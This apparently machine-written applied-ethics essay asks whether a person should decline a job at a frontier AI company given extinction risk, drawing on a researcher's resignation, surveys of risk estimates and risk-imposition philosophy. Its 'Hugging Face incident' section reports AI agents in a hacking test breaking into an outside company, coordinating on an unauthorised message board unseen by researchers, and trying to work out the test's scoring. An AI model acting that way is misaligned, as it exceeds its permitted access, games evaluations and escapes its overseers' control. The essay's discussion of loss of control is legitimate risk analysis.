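# Whether to refuse a job at an AI company because of existential risk

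## The job offer and the company's reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known of the frontier AI companies, the handful that train the most capable general AI models. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* reports that in 2023 their chief executives agreed that the danger of extinction from AI belongs alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The companies are still building the models and hiring. Whether this gives a person an ethical reason to turn down a job at one of them, and how strong a reason, is a question in applied ethics. The question is unusual partly because the feared harm is an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future), and partly because some of the people who say they fear it already work for the companies.

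### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon was one of them. He studied mathematics at Cambridge, joined OpenAI in 2023 and specialised in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, images and code before developers tune it for particular tasks. In 2026 he moved to Anthropic, which he considered the more cautious of the two. He resigned on 8 September 2026, aged 27.

Coxon probably stayed at Anthropic for four months, though accounts differ. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he gave that figure in an interview with Axios, and adds that employees must serve six months before their shares vest, so he left two months short of owning any. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese-language digest of New York Magazine's interviews with eight former AI company employees, dates his arrival to May, which fits four months. TechSpot (2026) dates his move to July,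 which would make his stay about two months.

He gave his reasons in a thread on X, which *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Self-improving superintelligence means AI that exceeds human intelligence and helps to design its own successors. He said that the people building these systems believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior people who choose calm words for the press express fear in private. He also objected to a private company deciding to enter the final stretch of the race, calling this a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

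He left because of two conclusions rather than any single discovery: that things are speeding up, and that "they're not under control", as he says in The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, a reprint of a TIME interview. During his years at OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he had assumed that governments would coordinate to slow development if they ever needed to. That assumption had made his job tolerable. The closest thing to a last straw was a conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the company's plans for the coming year. As 不懂经 summarises his recollection, some of the people in that conversation no longer expected government regulation to arrive in time, and had even less hope of international cooperation.

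Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried about what comes next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Fortune (2026) quotes Ian Krietzberg, an AI correspondent at Puck News, who complained that Coxon revealed no non-public information and no specific wrongdoing. Coxon more or less agrees. He rejects the word "whistleblower" and says that he was repeating in public what researchers tell each other privately. So his resignation is weak evidence that Anthropic behaves worse than it appears to. Although Coxon had seen plans that no applicant sees, most of his stated case rests on things an applicant can also find out, so somebody with a job offer can check most of it for themselves.

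### The reasoning he rejected

Coxon said Anthropic's staff keep building a technology they think might kill everyone because they "are locked in a race to get there first". In Coxon's account, they understand the stakes but expect nobody else to act responsibly, and conclude that they must build it themselves, despite the risk. This careful-leader argument assumes that someone will build superintelligence fairly soon, whatever any one company does, that the chance of catastrophe depends on who gets there first, and that the company is more careful than whoever would otherwise be first. The conclusion is that the company should stay at the front, even though its own work is dangerous. Anthropic relied on a version of this argument in February 2026, when it removed from its safety policy a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. According to *‘They’re playing with our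 lives’*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, the company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and everyone would be less safe.

None of this depends on thinking that speed is good in itself. Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on the subject in which he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," as quoted in The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*. Deliberate slowing of this kind, by one company or by several together, is called pacing. In February, Anthropic argued against stopping alone.

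Staff and former staff describe more mixed motives. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team and was speaking for himself, cited both commercial pressure and the fear of "less responsible" competitors. Jeff Wu, who worked at OpenAI for six years and then at Anthropic, thinks the two companies justify themselves differently. In 不懂经's summary of his account, OpenAI emphasizes the enormous benefits and plays down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic emphasizes the danger and how irresponsible OpenAI and China are, but both end up building the next model. NDTV reports that companies also argue that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without having some to study.

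Anthropic is also not alone in believing that it would build AI more safely than others. According to an older TIME profile, industry insiders had founded at least three companies on this belief: OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. At most one of them can be the safest at any given time, so an applicant has some reason to be wary when a recruiter makes the claim.

Coxon's objection is narrower than "gambling with our lives" suggests. He considers Anthropic's efforts genuine but, according to The Straits Times, denies that any company can responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. The careful-leader argument treats the options as "us first" or "them first", and he thinks there is another one. He was optimistic about agreements between American companies to pace development, and thought that preventing a global race might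 require a temporary ban on improving models. He wrote that rushing alignment (getting an AI system's behaviour to match what people intend) would require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available".

### Reasons, permissions and kinds of job

A reason to decline a job, such as a long commute, counts against taking it, but other considerations can outweigh it. A decisive reason outweighs everything on the other side, so that taking the job would be wrong. Many arguments about AI jobs go wrong because one person claims there is a reason to decline and another denies that there is a decisive one. Someone can consistently think that the risk of catastrophe counts heavily against joining Anthropic and that a particular person should still join. Even when a reason is outweighed, it means the job must offer more in return, so a high salary might justify a dull job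 but not a job at Anthropic.

Philosophers also distinguish permissible acts, which are not wrong to do, from required acts, which are wrong not to do. Turning down a job is nearly always permissible, because hardly anybody owes a company their labour. The dispute is over whether accepting is permissible too. Refusal is required if the reason to decline is decisive. If the reason is weaker, a person may accept, and someone who gives up a great deal by refusing may be doing something admirable but not required.

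These verdicts depend on what a person could know at the time. When TIME asked Coxon whether he regretted his years of work on the technology, he answered "Definitely", then said that the world had looked very different three years earlier. Someone can make a reasonable choice on the evidence available in 2023 and still regret it in 2026. That defence is harder to make for somebody who accepts an offer now.

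The job itself matters as much as the employer. Capabilities work mainly makes AI models more powerful or brings them sooner, and pretraining is one of the clearest examples. Will DePue, a former colleague, told the Hindustan Times that Coxon was "building the brain" while someone else trained it how to behave. Safety work, such as alignment research or tests for dangerous behaviour, aims to make AI systems less likely to cause a catastrophe. Support roles, such as recruiting, accounting, law and catering, help the whole company and so help both kinds of research. A friend of Coxon's once tried to talk him out of pretraining, saying it could be dangerous for the world. As the newspaper tells it, the friend was objecting to the work Coxon did rather than to OpenAI.

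Job titles are a poor guide to whether a role involves safety or capabilities work. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and easier to sell. Nolan reports that executives at both OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to claim that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, since more powerful models seem to stick to users' intentions better most of the time. By that argument, capabilities work would also be a kind of safety work, but Nolan adds that when a more powerful model does stray, the consequences can be more severe. The definitions above therefore classify work by its main effect, though people can honestly disagree about cases in the middle.

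Refusing an offer also differs from leaving a job, although the considerations overlap. Someone who leaves has already contributed, knows more, and usually has more to lose than an applicant, who gives up only a prospect. Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in 2024, the company tied his vested equity to a promise not to disparage it. He refused to sign and eventually kept the equity, according to 不懂经. Leaving can also be hard for reasons other than money. Coxon said that staying at a lab is a way of coping with powerlessness, because a person who can watch the next model being trained feels a little safer. An applicant does not yet have that feeling to overcome, which is one argument for deciding before signing anything.

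### The argument for declining

The case against taking the job goes like this:

1. The company's work carries a real chance of existential catastrophe.
2. The company has no right to impose that chance on everyone else.
3. The company's effort to be first raises the chance.
4. The new employee's work would add to the chance, or would make the employee complicit in the company's imposing it.
5. Nothing the employee would do there outweighs this.

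Therefore the person has a decisive reason to decline. Someone who accepts the other premises but thinks something might outweigh that reason still has a reason to decline, though it may not be decisive.

The "or" in premise 4 joins two different claims. Adding to the chance means making a difference to what happens. Complicity is moral responsibility for knowingly contributing to a wrong committed mainly by someone else, and many people think a person can be complicit even when the outcome would have been the same without them. Coxon seems to have had both in mind. Common Dreams quotes the Wall Street Journal's summary of his reasons, which was that "he doesn’t want to participate in an industrywide rush", and a person can say that without believing that their leaving will slow the rush.

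Few people need all five premises. Take a consequentialist, someone who judges acts only by their outcomes. When outcomes are uncertain, a consequentialist usually compares expected values: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. Let $p_1$ be the probability of catastrophe if the person takes the job and $p_0$ the probability if they do not. Let $L$ be how bad the catastrophe would be, and $B$ the net value of everything else that taking the job would bring about, compared with declining. The person should decline when

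$$(p_1 - p_0) \times L > B$$

Rights appear nowhere in this, so premise 2 does not apply. Complicity matters only where it has effects of its own. The decision then depends on the person's marginal contribution, the difference between what happens if they take the job and what happens if they do not. The overall level of danger does not settle the matter. If catastrophe is 20 per cent likely whether or not a given engineer joins, then $p_1 - p_0$ is zero, and the 20 per cent risk gives that engineer no reason to refuse.

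For a consequentialist, then, the claim that racing raises the chance is evidence about the sign of $p_1 - p_0$. If the careful-leader argument is right, helping the right company might lower the chance, and the same inequality would favour taking the job. Useful safety work has a similar effect because it lowers $p_1$. A consequentialist therefore weighs premises 4 and 5 together in a single calculation.

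A believer in rights holds instead that people have a claim not to be exposed to grave danger without their consent, and that whoever exposes them wrongs them whether or not the harm occurs. Philosophers call such exposure risk imposition. This person's case for refusing the job requires a real chance of catastrophe, the claim that the company has no right to impose that risk, and the complicity half of premise 4. It doesn't require premise 3, because a company that took its time could still be risking lives it has no right to risk. It also doesn't depend on one employee changing the odds.

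An absolutist, who thinks no benefit can justify violating a right, can leave out premise 5. Most people who believe in rights are more moderate and allow that a right gives way when enough is at stake, so they need the premise. But it is awkward for them because everyone's survival is at stake. The size of the danger makes the company's gamble look outrageous, but it also makes it look reasonable to allow an exception for somebody who might reduce the danger.

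Both routes depend on premise 1, which people inside the companies do not seem to dispute. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. He stayed at Anthropic, which he said "is trying its best". Coxon told TIME that he had discussed his decision with many colleagues and that they broadly agreed about the danger. He said they had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was to keep their heads down and make their own work as safe as possible.

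## How likely a catastrophe is, and how to weigh a small chance of one

Hubinger's figure is one man's opinion, and the colleagues Coxon spoke to had all chosen to work at a company that talks about the danger more than most. Surveys of AI researchers in general include many people who have not chosen to work at such a company.

### What AI researchers estimate

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The team asked how likely future AI advances were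 to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to what existential catastrophe means here.

The median answer was 10 per cent, so about half the respondents gave a lower figure and half a higher one. The mean was 18.3 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. When the team pooled this question with two variants of it, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. Earlier rounds used the same question:

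| Fielded | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 18.3% |

The doubling of the median between 2023 and 2024 is easy to overinterpret, because a change of wording made just as large a difference within the 2023 round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that randomly chosen groups were given different versions of the question. The general version had a median of 5 per cent, while a version about catastrophe caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" had a median of 10 per cent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. The mean also rose by only two points between 2023 and 2024. These medians can't support an estimate much more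 precise than "somewhere around 5 or 10 per cent".

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the first, smaller round drew 352 replies, from 21 per cent of the people contacted. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, gives a median of 5 per cent for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, the same as in 2016. In 2016, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By 2024 they had brought that date forward to 2042, but their estimates of the danger had changed much less. All of these answers predate the events of 2026.

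### Who answers, and who speaks up

The response rate was 15 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in 2024, so the results may suffer from a selection effect, with worried people more likely to reply. Grace addresses this concern in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly with data from 2023. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit when extinction came up. She grants that AI safety researchers were probably more likely to take part, but only 10.3 per cent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The most persuasive evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject had the same median, 5 per cent.

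That makes it unlikely that a small group of especially worried researchers produced the result, but it doesn't show that the respondents are good forecasters. Grace and her co-authors acknowledge this, and cite a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. People gave far lower estimates after seeing example odds for other improbable events. AI researchers' estimates may vary less with how the question is asked, but nobody knows how much less.

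Staff at frontier AI companies are probably under-represented, as Portfolio reports, because these companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts draws its names from. This could bias the result either way, since the companies employ some of the most frightened researchers and some of the most hopeful.

The effect of self-selection is much clearer in an audience that came for the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to people attending a talk at Harvard. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent range. Collections of insiders' statements call for similar caution. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) gathered warnings that staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind posted after Coxon resigned, and New York Magazine interviewed eight people who had left AI companies. Staff who think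 the danger is slight have less reason to post, and much less reason to leave and talk to a journalist. These collections show that serious people inside the companies are afraid, but they can't show what share of the staff feels that way.

Individual estimates vary enormously. Hubinger's 10 per cent, the figure in the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), is far from the highest. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50 per cent, with no time limit stated. It also reports second-hand that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the chance at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. A second-hand list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts Dario Amodei at 10 to 25 per cent and Yann LeCun, the former chief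 AI scientist at Meta, below 0.01 per cent.

Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. The same list gives 46 per cent for Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. That figure comes from his 2023 post *My views on "doom"*, where it is the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post he gave 22 per cent for an AI takeover and 20 per cent for most humans dying within those ten years. More recently, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him, without a number, as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

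The figures are also not independent measurements. Researchers read each other's estimates, and round numbers such as 10 per cent circulate. Language models learn from what people have published, so they probably repeat the same numbers. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), 241 models answered the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10 per cent, twice the researchers' median in the 2023 round.

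### The case against the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that the usual ways of estimating a probability don't work here. Insurers count past accidents, but there are no past AI extinctions to count, and the proposed comparisons (other technologies, or species displaced by cleverer ones) are too different. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's chance of hitting Earth from a theory of its motion, but there is no comparable theory of advanced AI. That leaves personal judgement, and putting a number on it makes it look more exact than it is. A good record at forecasting elections doesn't help much either, they argue, because a forecaster can be excellent on common events and badly wrong about very rare ones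 without anybody finding out.

Most of this seems right. It means that 10 per cent can't be treated as a measurement, and that an applicant should be suspicious of any argument that works at 10 per cent but fails at 5. But Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about policy, where a government needs reasons it can defend to people who disagree. A person with a job offer has to decide anyway, and deciding as if the chance were zero also relies on an estimate. Grace makes a similar point in the AI Impacts FAQ, where she argues that if decision-makers don't use the guesses of fairly well-informed people, they often rely on their own guesses without acknowledging it.

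In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball complains that journalists reported Coxon's and Hubinger's claims with very little inquiry into where those claims came from, because they assumed that the people who make a technology know best. He thinks the AI industry has drawn on a long history of stories about intelligent machines and cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. On this view, claims of danger make the companies look impressive, since only something extraordinary could be so dangerous. Ball allows that the companies now seem to believe the myth themselves.

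Ball's argument is a good reason not to defer to Hubinger simply because Hubinger works at Anthropic, but it is weaker evidence that Hubinger is wrong. People can believe something true for bad reasons, and a worry that suits a company's marketing may still be correct. The survey also gives some reason to doubt Ball's suspicion, since most of its respondents were probably not selling a frontier model, though they may have absorbed the same stories.

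Other sceptics argue that predictions of extinction don't explain how a clever machine would kill eight billion people. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who now leads AI science at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. In the same article, Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, addresses the popular suggestion that an AI might design a plague. He compares making a virus to building a Lego model without instructions, where temperature, order and environment all matter and one misplaced piece makes it collapse. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a system much smarter than today's could trick people into doing the laboratory work.

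*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) supports the sceptics by pointing out that the collapse of civilisation would not necessarily cause extinction, because people live in scattered places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees. Anyone who predicts extinction must therefore explain what would kill the survivors. This is a strong reason to consider literal extinction much less likely than a catastrophe of some kind. It is a weaker reason to dismiss permanent loss of control, which the survey question also covers and which could happen without everyone dying.

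*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the British research programme RAI UK, reports a different survey, in which only 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk when asked what worried them most, behind malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10 per cent) and misinformation (9 per cent). The two findings are compatible, because somebody can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about fraud, which is happening now.

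The evidence doesn't support an exact figure for the chance of catastrophe, but "a few per cent, possibly much more" seems a fair reading. That is enough for the premise that the company's work carries a real chance of catastrophe. It would be a mistake for an applicant to choose Irving's 50 per cent or LeCun's 0.01 per cent out of regard for either man. An applicant who puts the chance at one in a thousand has to believe that about half the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave estimates at least a hundred times too high. They may have, but the sceptics' arguments don't justify that much confidence, since those arguments mainly show that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is.

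### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents (models that take actions on a computer by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. According to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr, the researchers running the test did not know about the break-in. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

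This shows that AI systems can do harm without a person telling them to, and that a leading company can lose track of its own agents for days. But it was not a small-scale extinction attempt. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, OpenAI moved to contain them once it found out, and nothing suggests that they could have survived a determined effort to switch them off. A catastrophe would require much more capable agents with aims that conflict with human survival or control, and every attempt to stop them would have to fail.

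How much the incident should change someone's estimate of the risk depends on what they expected. Suppose a person gave catastrophe a 5 per cent chance and thinks such an incident is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Their odds of catastrophe were 1 to 19 and become 2 to 19, a probability of about 9.5 per cent. A person who already expected incidents like this, even in worlds that turn out fine, should hardly change their estimate.

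### Expected deaths

The inequality in the previous section multiplied a change in probability by the size of the loss. With about 8 billion people alive, a rise of one percentage point in the chance that everybody dies comes to

$$0.01 \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 80{,}000{,}000$$

expected deaths. This is roughly the number of people the Second World War killed. Nobody predicts 80 million deaths, since in this example either everyone dies or no one does. The figure says how much weight the risk should carry for someone who thinks that a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing a hundred people is as bad as killing one for certain. It also leaves out a future in which people survive but lose control, which needs a value of its own.

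The possible benefits of advanced AI can be large as well. About 60 million people die each year, mostly of diseases and old age. If advanced AI would eventually prevent most of those deaths, a sixteen-month delay would lead to about as many expected deaths as one percentage point of extinction risk. An optimist who cares only about people now alive can therefore accept a good deal of risk to avoid delay. The benefit is at least as speculative as the danger, and a safer route might bring the same cures a little later, but caution isn't automatically the better choice.

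If future generations count, the extinction risk far outweighs the delay. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years with a billion people on it at a time, there will be about $10^{16}$ future lives of normal length. One percentage point of extinction risk then means an expected loss of $10^{14}$ lives, over a million times the earlier total, while the harm from a sixteen-month delay stays the same. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he also considered the settlement of other galaxies, Bostrom calculated that for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

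Many philosophers reject the step. Some hold person-affecting views, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, and nothing can be bad for people who never exist. Others think it matters whether future people exist, but less than it matters to save existing ones. People who hold either view still have the 80 million to consider.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harms

Numbers like $10^{16}$ can make almost any probability look important, which many people take as a sign that the method has gone wrong. Bostrom himself wrote the best-known version of this objection, *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow and use magical powers to reward him. Pascal thinks this is absurdly unlikely, so the mugger raises the reward to so many extra happy days of life that, even multiplied by the tiny probability,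 it is worth more than the wallet. Pascal would maximize expected value by handing over the wallet, but almost everyone thinks he would be foolish to do so.

One response is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, which Bradley Monton defends in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and proposals vary widely. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk such men ignore. Monton sets his at about one in two quadrillion.

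Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), argues that fanaticism is less absurd than the alternatives. He defines it as the view that for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, however tiny, some prize is large enough to make that chance of winning it better than the certain benefit. Most people would give up a sure benefit for a 99 per cent chance of something a million times better. Reducing that chance by a hundredth of itself, in return for a prize a million times better again, looks like an equally good trade. After 2,000 such steps the chance is about two in a billion. Anyone who refuses the final gamble must either reject one of the steps, although each looks like a good trade, or accept that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Wilkinson thinks both are worse than fanaticism. One can agree that refusing the gamble has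 a real drawback and still refuse it.

The dispute over tiny chances doesn't matter for the world as a whole, because a chance between 1 and 50 per cent isn't tiny. People insure their houses against much smaller risks. But the dispute does matter for a single employee's decision. Suppose, for illustration, that taking a job raises the chance of extinction by one in ten million, which amounts to 800 expected deaths among people now alive. The employee may ignore that increase under Buffon's threshold but not under Monton's, because it is 200 million times larger than Monton's threshold.

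Buffon's threshold gives a bad answer here because so many people are in the same position. If 100,000 workers across the industry and its suppliers each add one in ten million to the chance of a catastrophe, together they add a percentage point, yet each can say that their own part was too small to count. Derek Parfit made the same point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using the example of nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million. A reactor has many components, each of which might have a one-in-a-million chance of failing disastrously on a given day. If the engineers ignored every such chance, then with enough reactors and enough days there would be a disaster fairly soon. If the threshold is applied to everybody's actions taken together, the risk from AI easily exceeds it.

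The mugger's promise also rests only on his word, and it becomes less credible as he promises more. The employee's small probability, by contrast, comes from multiplying the chance of a catastrophe that many informed people take seriously by the employee's small share in producing it. Acting on it is no more fanatical than acting on the small chance that one vote decides an election, or that one inspector catches a fault that would have brought down an aircraft.

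A better objection is that nobody can know whether so small an effect raises or lowers the risk. Suppose the employee thinks it 51 per cent likely that joining raises the chance of extinction by one in ten million, and 49 per cent likely that joining lowers it by the same amount. The expected change is an increase of two in a billion, or 16 expected deaths. That is still a lot for one job, but it depends on the difference between 51 and 49, which is a guess. If the employee counts the $10^{16}$ future people, the same guess makes a difference of 20 million expected lives, lost or saved depending on which way the employee leans. This seems a good reason not to base the decision on the largest numbers, even for someone whom Wilkinson has convinced. Estimating the size and direction of an employee's effect takes better evidence than a philosopher's example.

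### The Los Alamos calculation

Scientists have had to consider before whether their work could destroy the world. In 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley on the design of an atomic bomb, Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If the fusion released enough heat to ignite the air next to it, the reaction could spread around the planet. Hans Bethe did the calculations and found this extremely unlikely.

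The fullest version of the calculation is Los Alamos report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from August 1946, a year after the first bomb test, so it is better evidence of the physics than of what anyone knew before the test. The three physicists compared the rate at which burning nitrogen would produce energy with the rate at which the hot gas would lose it as radiation. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, the reaction dies out. They deliberately assumed that the fusion reactions were about as easy as they could be, and the losses were still greater. Even so, they ended by saying that the argument was complicated, that its experimental basis was poor, and that more work was highly desirable.

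The famous probability comes from an interview that Arthur Compton, who directed the wartime bomb research in Chicago, gave to the novelist Pearl Buck. In her account, published in 1959, he had decided to go ahead only if the chance of destroying the Earth was below about three in a million, and the calculation came out slightly lower. There are good reasons to doubt this account. LA-602 contains no such probability, and comparing energy gains with energy losses doesn't naturally produce one. Compton's 1956 memoir describes a stricter standard, that the bombs must never be made without a firm conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea. Bethe later denied that there had ever been a three-in-a-million chance. Buck may have misunderstood a remark, or Compton may have used a figure to convey "negligible" to someone who wasn't a physicist.

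A calculation can also be wrong, which puts a limit on how small a risk it can establish. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), write the chance of a disaster $X$, given a safety argument that is sound ($A$) or flawed ($\neg A$), as

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

If an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw would mean a 1 per cent chance of disaster, then the overall chance is about one in 100,000, nearly all of it from the possible flaw. Bomb designers have made this kind of mistake. They predicted that the 1954 Castle Bravo test would yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

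AI developers are in a much worse position to estimate the risk than the physicists were. Teller's worry was a definite claim about nitrogen, which three people could test with the physics they had. Nobody has a theory for calculating whether a system more intelligent than its makers will stay under their control. If Compton did set a limit of three in a million, Hubinger's 10 per cent is more than 30,000 times higher, and Hubinger is not an outlier among his colleagues. The parallel is also uncomfortable because, on any version of the story, a few scientists and officials decided what chance was small enough for more than two billion people who didn't know anyone was taking one.

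## Whether anyone may impose this risk on everyone else

A gamble can have a good expected value and still wrong the people exposed to it. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a one in a thousand chance of dying. Releasing the gas means 10 expected deaths and sending the repairman means 0.9, so a manager who maximizes expected value would send him in. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse, because sending the repairman would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. The expected-value calculation leaves out who bears the risk, who gains from it and who agreed to it. Hansson says it matters whether someone seeking a fortune risks their own life or another person's.

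He also doubts that the usual defence of expected value covers extinction. If a seat-belt law cuts a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about a hundred fewer people will die each year, because luck evens out over many accidents. Extinction can happen only once, so luck has no chance to even out. Expected value may still be the best guide to a single gamble, but nobody can promise that good outcomes will eventually make up for bad ones.

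### Why people may drive

A right not to be killed might seem to include a right not to be put at any risk of being killed. Taken strictly, that would forbid driving in any town where other people live, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Ignoring risks below a cut-off such as Buffon's doesn't solve the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick observed that people who believe in such rights think stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so they have no principled way to ignore small risks.

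Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that some arrangements override it. Driving is acceptable because the risks are exchanged. Other drivers may endanger me slightly because I may do the same to them, and we are all better off. The risks can also be of different kinds. I may live near a factory whose products I never use, while its customers live near one that makes things I buy. Requiring each risk to benefit the person who bears it would stop all traffic, because I gain nothing when strangers drive in my city. But requiring only that somebody benefit would let a company endanger one person to enrich another.

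Hansson adds a condition of fairness, because a society could give its lower class all the dangerous jobs and leave them only slightly better off than if they lived outside it. He concludes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

Flying passes this test about as well as driving. Passengers choose to fly, and although people under the flight path don't choose their risk, it is tiny and most of them gain something from aviation. After a crash, investigators find the cause and courts can compensate the families.

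Ordinary risks share some of the features that people find outrageous in AI. A frontier AI company's staff would die along with everyone else, but a pilot also dies with the passengers. AI endangers people who haven't agreed to the risk, but so do drivers, who endanger babies too young to agree to anything. AI differs in other ways. The estimated chance of catastrophe is a few per cent or more, and no tradition of testing supports the estimate. Someone who is afraid of flying can take a train, but nobody can opt out of extinction, and afterwards no one would be left to compensate or to learn from the mistake. The exchange is also one-sided. A farmer in Malawi doesn't impose any comparable danger on San Francisco, has no say in what Anthropic builds, and has no guarantee of a share in the proceeds. Under Hansson's rule, the company has to justify the risk to him in particular. It might be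 able to show that he can expect to benefit, but it would have much more trouble showing that the system is equitable.

### Prospects and outcomes

Contractualists also insist on justifying a risk to each person separately. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is right only if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and many small complaints can never together outweigh one large one. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge complaints by people's prospects beforehand (ex ante) or by what happens to them (ex post).

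In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) explains the dispute with a case from Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of perfect health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death, so about a thousand will die. A contractualist who looks at outcomes chooses the first vaccine, because a dead child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Frick looks at prospects and chooses the second. If perfect health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for every child, compared with 8 for the first. Scanlon originally judged by outcomes but later changed his position, crediting Frick.

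Some airline passengers will certainly die in crashes over the years, and their complaint is stronger than anyone's complaint about having to take the train. If we judged risks by outcomes alone, we would therefore have to forbid air travel. Judging by people's prospects before the flight instead lets each passenger weigh a tiny chance of death against the convenience of flying.

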